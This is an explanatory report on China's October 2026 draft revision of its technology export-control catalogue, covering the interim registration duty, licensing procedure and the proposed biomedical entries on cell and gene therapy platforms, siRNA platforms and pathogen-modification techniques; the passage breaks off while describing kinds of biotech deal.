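# Biomedicine and solar technologies in China's October 2026 draft export control catalogue

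## What did China propose in October 2026, and what already applies?

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists industrial and scientific know-how that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, in Chinese 商务部) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) have run it since 2001. In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, 商务部 (2026) and MOST proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 are in artificial intelligence, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar photovoltaics (the making of cells and panels that turn sunlight into electricity). The 17 biomedicine and solar entries concern two industries that do a lot of business abroad: drug developers that license new medicines to foreign companies, and manufacturers that sell solar production lines.

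The draft is not yet binding, but a second measure in the same announcement already applies. Since 16 October, anyone who exports one of the 40 technologies has had to register the export with MOFCOM beforehand. This interim requirement also covers deals already under way, so a Chinese biotech company or equipment maker with a foreign deal has to comply with it while planning for controls whose wording is not final.

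### The catalogue and its classes

The catalogue's legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law. The standing committee of China's legislature adopted the current text, 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), on 27 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Wei's *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (2025), which compares the old and new versions, shows that the first article now lists the protection of national sovereignty, security and development interests among the law's aims, whereas the old one mentioned only opening up, trade and the market economy. MOFCOM's spokesperson said in answers about the October draft, published by the state broadcaster's news service, that Article 20 of the law charges MOFCOM with drawing up, adjusting and publishing the catalogue together with other departments (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

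The working rules are in a lower-ranking instrument, the Regulations on the Administration of the Import and Export of Technologies, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Recent Changes in Chinese Export Controls*, the government released the first catalogue with these Regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2002. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since, most recently in July 2025.

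According to 商务部 (2025), companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can freely export technologies outside the catalogue, but must still register the contract with the authorities. Under the ministry's 2009 rules on contract registration, exporters ordinarily register within 60 days after the contract takes effect, and the contract is valid whether or not they have registered it.

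Each entry in the catalogue has a name, a code and a list of "control points" that define what it covers. In the English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the codes end in J for a ban (*jinzhi*, "prohibit") or X for a restriction (*xianzhi*, "restrict"). Battery cathode preparation, which the ministries added in July 2025, is 252604X. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, its control points cover the preparation of lithium iron phosphate, lithium manganese iron phosphate and the raw materials for phosphate cathodes. The entry does not cover methods for other cathode chemistries, though its name might suggest that it does. The October draft also uses control points, often with numerical thresholds. One restricted solar entry, for example, covers only polysilicon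 lines with an annual capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes.

### What counts as an export

Following the Regulations, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) defines a technology export as a transfer of technology from inside China to a place outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Examples in the Regulations include assigning a patent or the right to apply for one, licensing a patent, handing over trade secrets and providing technical services. Nothing physical has to cross the border, so a Chinese engineer who teaches the staff of a factory in Texas how to run a coating process is exporting technology, as is a company that contributes know-how instead of cash to a foreign joint venture.

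This definition applies regardless of the exporter's nationality. A foreign drug company's laboratory in Shanghai is also exporting if it sends a manufacturing protocol to its head office abroad. "Abroad" translates a Chinese term (境外) that regulators ordinarily take to include Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so a transfer to a holding company in Hong Kong does not avoid the rule.

The spokesperson said that the controls would not cover goods made with the listed technologies. Answering a question about AI models, the spokesperson explained that the test is whether the restricted technology itself moves from China to abroad. A provider needs a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's machines overseas, but not to answer a foreign customer's queries, because the customer receives only the model's output. By the same test, selling a drug or a solar panel abroad would not need a licence,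 because the buyer receives the product but not the method of making it. The solar entries contain an exception for machines, as the draft would also control "key and core equipment" that embodies a listed technology.

### How the catalogue differs from the dual-use list

China's well-known export controls on rare earths, gallium and graphite belong to a separate system, the dual-use list, which covers goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its legal basis is the Export Control Law of 2020 and the regulations on dual-use items under that law. MOFCOM and the customs administration cite both as authority in their yearly licensing schedule, 商务部's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). MOFCOM formally distinguishes the two systems in its notice of the July 2025 revision, which appears in English as Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the "Catalogue of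 Technologies Prohibited and Restricted* (2025). The notice places dual-use technologies under export control management, meaning the Export Control Law.

Dual-use controls and the catalogue also traditionally serve different purposes. In *Rethinking technology export controls* (June 2026), the consultancy Trivium China wrote that Beijing uses dual-use controls as an instrument of statecraft, often in retaliation, whereas the catalogue protects process know-how that matters to China's industrial competitiveness. Trivium called the catalogue "routine industrial policy, not economic warfare". The October draft fits that description less well than earlier revisions did. MOFCOM's spokesperson justified the solar entries by the growing use of photovoltaics in spaceflight, defence and unmanned equipment, and the ban on pathogen technologies by biosecurity, which are reasons one would expect under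 the Export Control Law. The spokesperson also called the revision a normal part of managing technology trade and said that it targets no country, region or entity.

The difference that matters most to a buyer abroad is that MOFCOM can aim the dual-use system at a particular country or company. In January 2026, MOFCOM (2026) tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, citing the Japanese leader's remarks about armed intervention in the Taiwan Strait. Exporters may no longer ship these items where the end use or end user would strengthen Japan's military capabilities, according to the law firm alert Greenberg Traurig's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan* (2026). In April, MOFCOM (2026) put seven entities from the European Union on a restricted list, including the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal, and barred organisations and individuals outside China from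 passing Chinese-origin dual-use items on to them.

The catalogue has no such list of names. Each entry describes a technology and applies whether the recipient is in Germany or Brazil. The Regulations bind the exporter and contain no comparable rule about what a foreign recipient later does with the technology. But a restricted technology needs a licence for each deal, the official who decides knows who the recipient is, and nothing in the Regulations obliges the authorities to treat all recipients alike. If a technology is prohibited, no buyer can obtain it, even one whose government is friendly with China.

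### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

Announcement No. 48 has a short main text and long annexes. MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control handled it, and only MOFCOM and MOST signed it. The main text gives the number of technologies in each field, invites comments and sets up the registration duty. One annex lists the 40 entries with policy notes, and another contains the registration form.

The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26, according to the spokesperson's answers published by 央视新闻. The biomedicine entries cover pathogens, cell and gene therapy, and siRNA drugs, which are medicines made of short double-stranded RNA that silences a chosen gene. The solar entries cover the production chain from polysilicon through wafers to cells. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*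 (2026) lists among the proposed bans the process platforms for cell and gene therapies and siRNA drugs, which are reusable methods for making many medicines. It also lists the production of perovskite and tandem solar modules, a newer kind of panel.

The ministries proposed exempting some technology licences to foreign companies from the controls and making others eligible for an "automatic licence", a simplified approval. The spokesperson said automatic licences would also cover exports of restricted biomedical technologies for public health emergencies, humanitarian relief and joint research that draws on resources abroad. The ministries would also remove technologies that are no longer advanced from the catalogue.

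Anyone could comment by email, fax or letter between 16 October and 15 November 2026 on the choice of technologies, the technical thresholds, the form of control and the proposed relaxations. Organisations had to put their official seal on their comments. This was a second round of consultation, as the spokesperson said the ministries had already worked on an assessment with research institutes and industry bodies and listened to the main companies. That presumably explains why many of the thresholds are so specific.

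These changes are still only proposed. A company can lawfully sell a foreign buyer a cell-therapy platform that the draft would prohibit, as long as no existing catalogue entry covers it and the company tells MOFCOM first. The current catalogue already includes some biomedical technologies, as the spokesperson pointed out.

### Interim registration, step by step

The registration duty began on the day of publication, with no grace period, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministries set no other end date, so any delay to the catalogue would extend the duty.

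An exporter first has to decide whether its technology is on the draft list. MOFCOM leaves this judgement to the company, although the spokesperson said that companies with difficulties can consult either ministry. An engineer may need only a few minutes to check a solar entry with a numerical threshold. The decision is harder for a biotech company, which has to judge whether its way of making a therapy is a "process platform" or only a method for making one product.

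Next comes the question whether the deal is of a kind that needs registration. 商务部 named three triggers:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology to a party abroad, for instance by assigning the patents;
- the exporter licenses a technology held in China for use abroad;
- the owner of a technology held in China, or the person or company that actually controls it, changes to a foreign party.

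Most Chinese drugs reach foreign companies through out-licences, which let the foreign partner develop or sell the drug abroad while the Chinese company keeps ownership of the technology. The draft would exempt some of these licences. But the interim duty, read literally, already applies to any licence of a listed technology, including one that the final rules may exempt. The main text of the announcement does not resolve this, so a cautious exporter would register.

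Under the announcement, a change of owner or controller can require registration even when no technology leaves China. Suppose a foreign drug company buys a majority of the shares in a biotech company in Suzhou. The laboratory and staff stay where they are and no document leaves the country, but registration is required because the actual controller is now foreign. The ministries evidently want to know about acquisitions, in which a buyer obtains the whole capability at once without any formal transfer of technology. The Regulations mention investment as a way of exporting technology, but they refer to technology moving out of China. It is unclear whether the final rules will require a licence for a purely corporate change of control, or forbid one where the company owns a prohibited technology. The answer will have large consequences for anyone who plans to buy a Chinese biotech firm.

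MOFCOM may also require registration in situations the draft does not name, "by notice or other means", so it can widen the duty without revising the draft. The spokesperson added that every export of the listed key and core solar equipment needs registration, which the main text does not spell out. A manufacturer that ships such a machine to a customer in India has to register even if the sales contract does not mention patents or know-how.

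Exporters register online, in the technology trade section of MOFCOM's business platform. They identify themselves and the recipient, and state the destination country or region, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the export. One form can cover several technologies that go to the same recipient at the same time, but otherwise each export needs its own form.

The duty to register covers exports that had begun by 16 October but were not complete. This may be the provision with the widest immediate effect, because technology is seldom transferred all at once. A licensor may sign in 2025, send the first manufacturing documents in spring 2026, and then support the licensee's engineers for another two years. A supplier may have half the machines for a solar line in Saudi Arabia and the other half at a port in Jiangsu. Both would have had to register in mid-October, while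 still performing contracts signed under the old rules. The main text gives no test for when an export is complete, so it is unclear whether a licence ends with the last delivery of documents or only when the licensee's right to use the technology expires. Under the second reading, a great many older licences would need registration.

### Can registration stop a deal?

The interim duty to register exports, as written in the announcement, involves no approval or waiting period. The announcement provides no ground for refusal and sets no penalty for failing to register. An exporter may go ahead once it has filed a complete form. The duty resembles the contract registration that already applies to free technologies, except that the exporter must file before the export, so the government learns of the deal while it can still react. The ministries did not suspend the older duty, so an exporter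 presumably has to make both filings.

The spokesperson said registration was meant to help the government learn about demand for exports, improve management and guard against potential risks, and cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the legal basis. Before the 2025 revision, that law let MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict or ban the export of a specific technology that was not in the catalogue. The revised law seems likely to retain this power, since the ministries said they acted "with approval". If it does, MOFCOM could halt a registered deal, but only by a separate decision. There is no sign that it has made one against any export of the 17 technologies.

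A more ordinary risk is that a ban takes effect before a transfer is finished. A company that agreed in November 2026 to transfer ownership of a platform in stages over a year might complete half of the transfer before the revised catalogue takes effect. The remaining stages would then be exports of a prohibited technology. The main text has no transitional rule to protect such a contract, and registration gives the exporter no right to finish it. Companies therefore have a reason to finish transfers quickly or to include a contract clause covering a ban that takes effect midway.

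### How a company obtains a licence

Once the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of the restricted technologies will follow a procedure that has existed for more than twenty years. The Regulations, as amended in 2020, provide for two rounds of approval, one before the parties begin substantive negotiations and one after they sign.

In the first round, the exporter applies for permission to pursue the deal, and the authorities have 30 working days to decide. Under ministerial measures from 2009, which the Ministry of Commerce still listed in 2025 among the rules exporters must follow, provincial commerce and science departments review the application. The commerce department considers whether the export is consistent with China's trade policy, industrial export policy and international commitments. The science department considers whether it endangers national security and whether it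 fits the country's policies on science and industrial technology. These criteria are broad enough that an official who wanted to refuse could easily find a reason. If both departments agree, the exporter receives a letter of intent, valid for three years.

The exporter needs this letter before it may hold substantive negotiations or make a binding promise to the foreign side. After signing, it submits the contract, the letter and a list of the technical documents it will hand over. The authorities check that the contract is genuine and decide on the licence within 15 working days. The contract takes effect on the day they issue the licence.

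The official time adds up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, which is tolerable because a large licensing deal takes many months anyway. The order of the steps is more awkward. Companies in cross-border deals usually sound each other out, agree on the main terms, and then seek government approval. For a restricted technology in China, they need the first approval before they can negotiate terms. A foreign company comparing a Chinese technology with an American one will notice that the Chinese owner is not yet allowed to discuss a price.

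The spokesperson said that exporters of controlled solar technology, including those that install, commission, improve or upgrade production lines abroad, will have to apply for a licence and present it when they handle foreign exchange, banking, tax and customs matters. This partly addresses the difficulty of controlling know-how, because the bank that handles the customer's payment can ask for the licence even though customs officers can't inspect what an engineer knows.

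The Regulations set the same penalties for exporting a prohibited technology and for exporting a restricted one without a licence. Serious cases are crimes, and prosecutors can charge smuggling, illegal business operations or the disclosure of state secrets. In lesser cases, the authorities may apply the penalties of the Customs Law, or MOFCOM may issue a warning, confiscate the illegal gains and impose a fine of one to five times their amount. MOFCOM may also withdraw the company's permission to engage in foreign trade. An exporter that exceeds the scope of its licence risks a fine of one to three times the gains. If a biotech company earned 10 million dollars from an unlicensed export, MOFCOM could confiscate the 10 million and fine the company up to 50 million more.

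### Is the automatic licence new?

The term "automatic licence" is old in Chinese trade law, but its use here seems to be new. Before the 2025 revision, the Foreign Trade Law provided for automatic licences for certain *goods* that traders could import or export freely. MOFCOM used them to track the trade and had to grant one to any trader who applied before customs clearance. The Regulations as amended in 2020 have no equivalent for technology. They provide only for bans, licensing in two rounds and the registration of contracts, which are also the only routes that MOFCOM described in July 2025. An automatic licence for a technology on the *restricted* list would apply the speed of the old system for goods to a class that otherwise requires a review of every deal.

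How the automatic licence would work remains vague. The spokesperson said some exports could leave practically as soon as the exporter declares them, but was talking about AI. The only statement about biomedicine is that certain exports qualify. The announcement includes no application form or time limit for an automatic licence, and it does not specify whether the exporter would still have to wait for a letter of intent before negotiating. For a drug developer, most of the concession's value would depend on that last point. If the authorities have to approve every qualifying application, the automatic licence is close to registration. If they may move a case that worries them into the ordinary procedure, a developer could not promise a foreign partner a closing date until it had the licence.

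### Where the draft stands in December 2026

The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries have given no date for adoption. No adopted version is known as of early December 2026, but evidence for the weeks since the deadline is thin, so exporters may want to check MOFCOM's announcements before relying on the October text. The last revision took a little over six months, from a call for comments on 2 January 2025 to publication on 15 July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At the same pace, the new catalogue would arrive around the end of April 2027, but it would add forty entries, whereas the last revision added one and amended another. The July 2025 changes took effect the day the ministries published them, so companies cannot count on notice between the final text and the first ban.

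## Which biomedical technologies would be controlled?

The October draft lists five biomedical technologies. It would ban the export of three and restrict the export of two, according to the business news service Caixin (财新网) in *禁止出口目录拟增列部分生物医药技术，涉及CGT、小核酸等* (2026). For both cell and gene therapy and siRNA drugs, the ministries would ban the export of process platforms and restrict the export of methods for finding new drug targets. They would also ban the export of techniques for altering pathogens.

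Yicai Global mentions two pathogen techniques, genetic modification and serial passage, but they may share one entry. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, names the cell and gene therapy platform without siRNA drugs. If the siRNA platform also has its own entry, listing the two pathogen techniques separately would make four bans instead of three.

| Technology | Class | Exceptions |
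|---|---|---|
| Proprietary process platforms for cell and gene therapy | Prohibited | Licences and contract research or manufacturing that leave ownership in China |
| Proprietary process platforms for siRNA drugs | Prohibited | The same |
| Genetic modification of pathogens, and enhancement of their traits by directed serial passage | Prohibited | None announced |
| Proprietary technologies for discovering and validating new targets for cell and gene therapy | Restricted | Automatic licence for out-licences, health emergencies, humanitarian relief and some joint research |
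| Proprietary technologies for discovering and validating new targets for siRNA drugs | Restricted | The same |

"Proprietary" translates "with independent intellectual property rights", a stock phrase in Chinese policy that usually means a Chinese organisation developed and owns the technology. The entries would presumably not cover a platform that a Chinese company has licensed from a foreign owner. The first CAR-T therapy on the Chinese market, approved in 2021, was based on such a licence. Fosun Kite made it in Shanghai with technology from the American company Kite. Yicai Global's description of the pathogen entry has no such qualifier, so that entry would apply regardless of who owns the technique.

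### Cell and gene therapy platforms

A cell therapy is a medicine whose active ingredient is living cells. In a gene therapy, the active ingredient is genetic material that changes how the patient's own cells work. Some products are hard to classify, and China's drug regulator defined the boundary only in July 2026, as 虎嗅网's *In vivo CAR-T定义为基因治疗，CDE给细胞治疗划线* (2026) explains. A product is a cell therapy if the manufacturer modifies the cells outside the body, and a gene therapy if it delivers genetic material that modifies cells inside the body. The export entry covers both, so a company does not need to know which category its platform falls into to tell whether it is on the list.

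Doctors use CAR-T, the best-known cell therapy, mainly against blood cancers. T cells are immune cells that kill infected or abnormal cells, but they often fail to recognise a tumour. The manufacturer therefore gives them a gene for an artificial protein, the chimeric antigen receptor (CAR). The outer part of the receptor, usually taken from an antibody, binds to a protein on the cancer cell, and the inner part then switches on the T cell.

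To make a dose, a hospital first draws the patient's blood, and a machine separates out the white cells and returns the rest. At the factory, technicians isolate the T cells and stimulate them to divide. They then add a viral vector, typically a virus engineered so that it can't multiply, which carries the receptor gene into the cells' DNA. The cells grow in culture until there are enough for a dose, which takes one to two weeks in most processes. The factory checks the batch for contamination, measures what share of the cells carry the receptor and how well they kill cancer cells, and then freezes the batch. Before the infusion, the patient has a short course of chemotherapy, which helps the new cells establish themselves.

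A 23-year-old man with lymphoma said the last step of CAR-T treatment felt like any other drip, according to 河南日报's *"特种兵"上路，先系"安全带"* (2026). He joined a trial at a hospital in Zhengzhou in 2022, after chemotherapy and a stem-cell transplant had failed. Four years later his tumour had disappeared. One patient proves little about how well the treatment works in general, but his case shows why the product is so hard to reuse, since the cells came from him and would be of no use to the next patient.

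The know-how carries over from one therapy to another. To treat a different cancer, a company replaces the stretch of the gene that codes for the outer part of the receptor. It can keep its equipment, its tests and its methods for producing the vector and for stimulating, growing and freezing the cells. The new therapy still needs its own safety studies and clinical trials, but the company does not have to develop a manufacturing process from scratch. Kang Zisheng of the investment firm 浩悦资本 compared a platform to a hen and a single drug to an egg in *细胞基因治疗和小核酸药迎出口新规* (第一财经, Yicai's Chinese edition, 2026).

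One example is FasTCAR, a platform from the Chinese company Gracell that cuts the time needed to make the cells from weeks to about a day. The shorter wait matters to patients whose cancer is advancing. The drug company AstraZeneca acquired the platform by buying Gracell, a deal announced in late 2023. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that Fierce Biotech cites the purchase as one the draft might have covered.

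The line between a product and a platform is much less clear, and MOFCOM's spokesperson did not say how to draw it. A company with one CAR-T therapy also has a vector process, a culture recipe and a set of tests that it could use for a second. If a process counts as a platform because it could be reused, nearly every CAR-T manufacturer in China owns a prohibited platform. A young firm with a single product would own none if the company must already have made several drugs with the process.

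### Platforms for siRNA drugs

A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into messenger RNA, then reading the messenger RNA to assemble the protein. An siRNA drug interrupts the process between these two steps. The drug has two RNA strands, each a little over twenty letters long. Inside the cell, a group of proteins takes up the drug, discards one strand and uses the other as a guide. When the guide finds a messenger RNA with the matching sequence, the proteins cut it, and the cell makes less of the protein it encodes. The gene stays intact, so the effect wears off in time, but a small dose can last for months because one guide strand can destroy many messenger RNAs in succession.

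These drugs were held back for years because enzymes in the blood break down natural RNA within minutes and the immune system may treat it as a sign of viral infection. Chemists solved much of this by altering the RNA's sugar units and some of the links between them, so that enzymes break down the strand less easily but the cell's machinery can still use it. They had to determine by experiment which positions tolerate which changes.

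Delivery was the harder obstacle, because siRNA is too large and too strongly charged to cross a cell's membrane. Chemists can now get it into liver cells by attaching a cluster of three units of a sugar called GalNAc. The sugar binds to a receptor that other cells mostly lack, and the liver cell draws both the drug and the receptor inside. Only a small part of the drug escapes into the cell fluid, where it can work, but that is enough. The patient needs an injection under the skin every few months.

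The sugar and the chemical changes have little to do with which gene the drug silences, so a company can reuse them in other drugs. The American company Alnylam used the same delivery principle in inclisiran, whose RNA sequence matches a gene that raises cholesterol, and in vutrisiran, whose sequence matches a gene for a protein that can build up in the heart and nerves. To find a good sequence, chemists still have to screen many candidates and discard those that also silence other genes. But a buyer of the whole platform would get the part that took longest to develop, and could apply it to any suitable gene in the liver.

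Chinese companies came late to this field. *小核酸药物行业图谱* (2023), a Tsinghua University study by Zhu Yashu and Hu Xing, found no Chinese-developed drug of this kind on the market and a heavy dependence on foreign processes, patents and instruments. It also noted that Chinese academic work concentrated on delivery. In October 2026 Kang told 第一财经 that the gap between Chinese companies and the world's best had become very small. He works in the deal business and has an incentive to be optimistic, but foreign companies have been paying for Chinese siRNA drugs, which lends his claim some support. The next advance would be a delivery method that reaches other organs as reliably as GalNAc reaches the liver, and a Chinese company that found one would own the kind of platform the ministries want to keep in China.

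Announcement No. 48 uses the term "small nucleic acid drugs", which English-language reports translate as siRNA. In the broad sense that Zhu and Hu describe, the Chinese term also includes antisense drugs (single strands that bind to messenger RNA), microRNAs, and aptamers (strands that fold up and bind to proteins). The draft may therefore apply to companies with antisense platforms.

The fields also overlap in the other direction. The gene therapies listed in the health ministry's guidance for clinical research, *生物医学新技术临床研究备案指导清单（第1版）*, include techniques that deliver small nucleic acids into cells to silence a gene, so some siRNA platforms could belong to both fields. The classification makes no practical difference for platforms, because both entries are bans with the same exceptions.

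### Discovery and validation of new targets

A target is the molecule in the body that a drug acts on. For a CAR-T therapy it is a protein on the surface of the cancer cell, and for an siRNA drug it is the messenger RNA of a particular gene. Drug developers find targets by comparing, for instance, the genes of sick and healthy people or the surface proteins of tumours and normal tissue. Most candidates do not lead to a drug. One reason is that a gene may be more active in patients as a result of the disease without being a cause of it.

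Validation tests whether acting on the target would help, and what harm it might do. Researchers switch the gene off in cells or animals and observe the effects. Sometimes they can also study people born with a faulty copy of the gene. People with a faulty copy of *PCSK9*, the gene that inclisiran silences, have low cholesterol, little heart disease and no obvious ill effects. For CAR-T, the main concern is damage to healthy tissue. CD19, the target of the first approved CAR-T therapies, is also present on normal B cells, so the treatment kills those as well. Patients can live without B cells for a time, but a treatment that destroyed heart muscle would kill them.

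The draft entries cover the technologies for doing this work, such as screening systems and test models, and they apply to *new* targets. Xinhua's wording is stronger and could be translated as "entirely new". A method for making a better therapy against CD19 would therefore seem to fall outside these entries. It is less certain how the ministries would treat the results of using a controlled technology. If a biotech company shows that an unknown protein is a good target and sells its data to a foreign buyer, it exports knowledge of the target and perhaps none of the method. The title of the entry fits the method better than the data, but an official could plausibly argue that validation data are part of the technology.

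The Xinhua report contains another qualifier, which Yicai Global leaves out. It describes the restricted technology as target discovery for *universal* cell and gene therapies. In the CAR-T industry, "universal" ordinarily means a therapy made from a healthy donor's cells, which can be made in bulk and stored until needed. Unlike a patient's own cells, donor cells may attack the patient or be destroyed by the patient's immune system. Companies usually deal with this by editing genes in the donor cells, so a "new target" in this field could also be a gene worth editing. If the qualifier has its ordinary meaning, the restriction is much narrower than English-language reports suggest and would not cover technologies for finding targets for therapies made from a patient's own cells.

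The draft bans exports of the platforms but only restricts exports of the target technologies, even though drug development starts with a target. One likely reason is that knowledge of a target is hard to keep secret. Researchers publish their findings, competitors read the patents, and within a few years a dozen companies may be working on the same protein. A manufacturing process can stay secret for much longer. The ban is also the lighter rule for a company that wants to keep ownership and grant a licence, because licensing out a platform is exempt, while licensing out a target technology requires at least an automatic licence.

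### The pathogen entry

The third ban covers techniques for genetically modifying disease-causing microbes and for strengthening their traits by serial passage, which means growing a microbe through many generations so that it changes. Scientists often call work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities "gain-of-function" research. Some of this research helps them understand which natural strains could become dangerous. Such research could also produce a microbe that escapes from a laboratory or that someone releases on purpose.

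Governments have been tightening their rules on such work, and the United States did so a month before the Chinese draft. A White House policy, described in 科技导报's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), ends federal funding for seven kinds of high-risk research, including work likely to make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. Institutions that break the rule can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy also bars federal money for researchers in China and some other countries. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials interpret it.

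The American rule governs which research the government funds. The Chinese entry would stop the techniques from being exported but leave research inside China to other laws. Both governments need wording that covers dangerous work without covering everything else, and the Chinese wording is broad, at least in Yicai Global's translation. Vaccine developers also modify pathogens, often to weaken them, and the viral vectors used to produce CAR-T therapies are derived from viruses that cause disease. The ministries probably do not mean to ban the export of either technology, but exporters would want the control points to make that clear.

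*China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms* (Liu, 2026) groups the pathogen techniques with the drug platforms as things that foreigners could no longer acquire, but the two kinds of ban work differently. A Chinese company may let a foreign partner use its CAR-T platform as long as it remains the owner. The pathogen techniques are dangerous to use whoever owns them, so an exemption for licences would defeat the purpose of the ban, and the spokesperson announced none. The concession for public health emergencies applies only to restricted technologies, so a Chinese laboratory could not rely on it to teach a pathogen technique to a foreign partner in a pandemic.

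The official reasons also differ. In *对于拟增列的生物医药技术主要有哪些考虑？商务部回应* (2026), carried by the financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), the spokesperson cited health and biosecurity for the pathogen ban. The spokesperson gave no comparable reason for banning the sale of drug platforms, only assurances about how much cooperation would remain possible. Hu Haitao, a microbiologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) that the platform ban was meant to prevent transfers that pull a technology up by the roots (*防范"拔根式"转让*, 2026). Zhu Haidan, an analyst at the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, said in Yicai (第一财经) that the pathogen entry concerned the spread of high-risk technology, while the platform entries concerned industrial interests.

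Both purposes fit the general principles at the front of the catalogue's 2023 edition. These allow a ban to protect national security or the public interest, to protect human, animal or plant health, or to meet a treaty obligation. Any of these grounds could justify a pathogen ban, including the treaty ground, because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to help others make such weapons. Only national security or the public interest could justify a ban on selling a drug platform, and the ministries would need to interpret those terms broadly.

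### What the catalogue already contains

Medicine has been in the catalogue since at least 2008, when it covered the processing of traditional Chinese medicines, the chemical synthesis of drugs and the production of biotechnology drugs, according to 第一财经. In 2020 the ministries removed some of these controls, deleting three export bans on technology for producing caffeine, vitamin B2, and synthetic and semi-synthetic drugs, according to the official list of that year's changes. All three bans covered an older industry that competed in bulk chemicals.

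BioCentury's *Impact of China's export restrictions on biopharma dealmaking likely limited* (2020) reported that the same revision restricted newer fields, including gene manipulation, the manufacture of biological drugs and advanced DNA sequencing. It expected little effect on deals because many Chinese biotech companies were then licensing in foreign drugs and had few of their own to license out, a reason that no longer holds.

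In 2023 the ministries prohibited the export of cell cloning and gene editing technologies for use in humans. According to Citeline's *China Planning To Ban Gene Editing Technology Exports*, the draft of that entry included gene-editing tools such as CRISPR and the transfer of cell nuclei. The 2023 ban is the control most similar to the new entries, and it could cause trouble for some of the companies that the October draft is supposed to reassure. Universal CAR-T therapies usually depend on gene editing, as do the treatments of the Chinese company 正序生物, which is testing a therapy that changes single letters of DNA in patients with the inherited blood disease thalassaemia. Under the October draft, such a company could freely license its platform abroad as a gene therapy platform. Whether it could also license the platform's editing technique depends on how officials read the 2023 ban, which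 the new exemptions do not mention.

The titles of the older entries name a substance or a technique, such as caffeine or gene editing. Four of the five new titles also refer to ownership, and two of them to a "platform", which is more a business term than a biological one. The ministries would also extend controls to the research stage of drug development for the first time, since a target technology yields knowledge long before there is anything to manufacture.

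### What the draft leaves out

The new biomedical controls in Announcement No. 48 cover only its three fields. They leave out antibodies, antibody-drug conjugates (antibodies that carry a toxic drug to a cancer cell) and small molecules (conventional chemical drugs, often taken as tablets), which together make up most of the drugs that Chinese companies develop. Two of the largest recent deals that Kommersant lists are for drugs outside the controls. Pfizer's agreement with 3SBio is for an antibody with two targets, and Novo Nordisk's with KBP BioSciences was for a small molecule.

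The existing catalogue may already cover technologies that the draft leaves out. For example, a company that wants to transfer an antibody production process abroad still has to check the existing restriction on biological drug manufacturing. It is less clear how the rules would apply to hybrid products. Several companies are attaching siRNA to antibodies to reach muscle and other tissues that GalNAc cannot reach. A platform for making such drugs is both an antibody platform and an siRNA platform, and the cautious assumption is that the siRNA part would bring it under the ban.

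## Which biotech deals would be banned, and which could go ahead?

Under the draft, a Chinese company could not transfer ownership of either kind of listed drug platform, cell and gene therapy or siRNA, to a foreign party. It could still license the platform to a foreign party, or use it for contract research and production for foreign customers, as long as it kept ownership. The exemption quoted by 第一财经 ends its list of permitted arrangements with "and the like" (等), so others that leave ownership in China could also qualify.

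Wang Han, a senior partner at the Chinese law firm Hui Ye, told 第一财经 that the ministries would in substance ban only the transfer of a platform's ownership and let companies grant others the right to use it. Her typical examples of a transfer were assigning patents or trade secrets outright, contributing the platform to a foreign company in exchange for shares, and signing a contract that permanently gives up every right to dispose of the platform. In the last case, the company could be breaking the ban even though the patent register still shows it as the owner.

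This is an unusual test for an export control. Under American rules, for example, a company exports a controlled technology by revealing it to a foreigner, regardless of who holds the patents. China's own Regulations also count a licence as an export. Exempting licences would therefore let much knowledge leave the country. The Chinese owner would still decide who else may use the platform, and could keep using it to make new drugs.

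### Exemption or automatic licence?

Published accounts differ on how lenient the rules would be for licensing deals that leave ownership in China. The summary of the announcement in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) says these deals would receive "automatic licences and other facilitating measures", and makes no distinction between the biomedical technologies. According to Yicai Global, platform licensing deals of this kind would be exempt from the controls. A company with an exempt deal would not have to apply, whereas one that needed an automatic licence would have to file an application and might have to wait for a decision.

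The spokesperson's answers, which 华尔街见闻 prints in full, largely settle the matter by treating platforms and target technologies separately. Licensing a platform, or using it for contract research or production, would not be controlled. Licensing a technology for discovering and validating targets would qualify for an automatic licence. Xinhua reports the same distinction. The shorter statement in the announcement's summary seems to combine the two rules, and the phrase "other facilitating measures" is broad enough to include an exemption.

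财新网 also reports that the draft itself excludes some forms of cooperation and eases the rules for others, so the spokesperson is unlikely to have invented the distinction. But answers to the press don't have the force of law, so a company that wants certainty would need the final catalogue to state the exemption in the platform entries.

An exempt licence would presumably be as free to export as a technology outside the catalogue, so the company could negotiate before telling the government anything.

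### The main kinds of deal

An **out-licence of one drug** usually covers every country except China. The partner pays a sum on signing, further sums as the drug passes set milestones, and then a share of sales. Wang said the ban targets platforms and does not cover the transfer of overseas rights in a drug, so these deals could go ahead.

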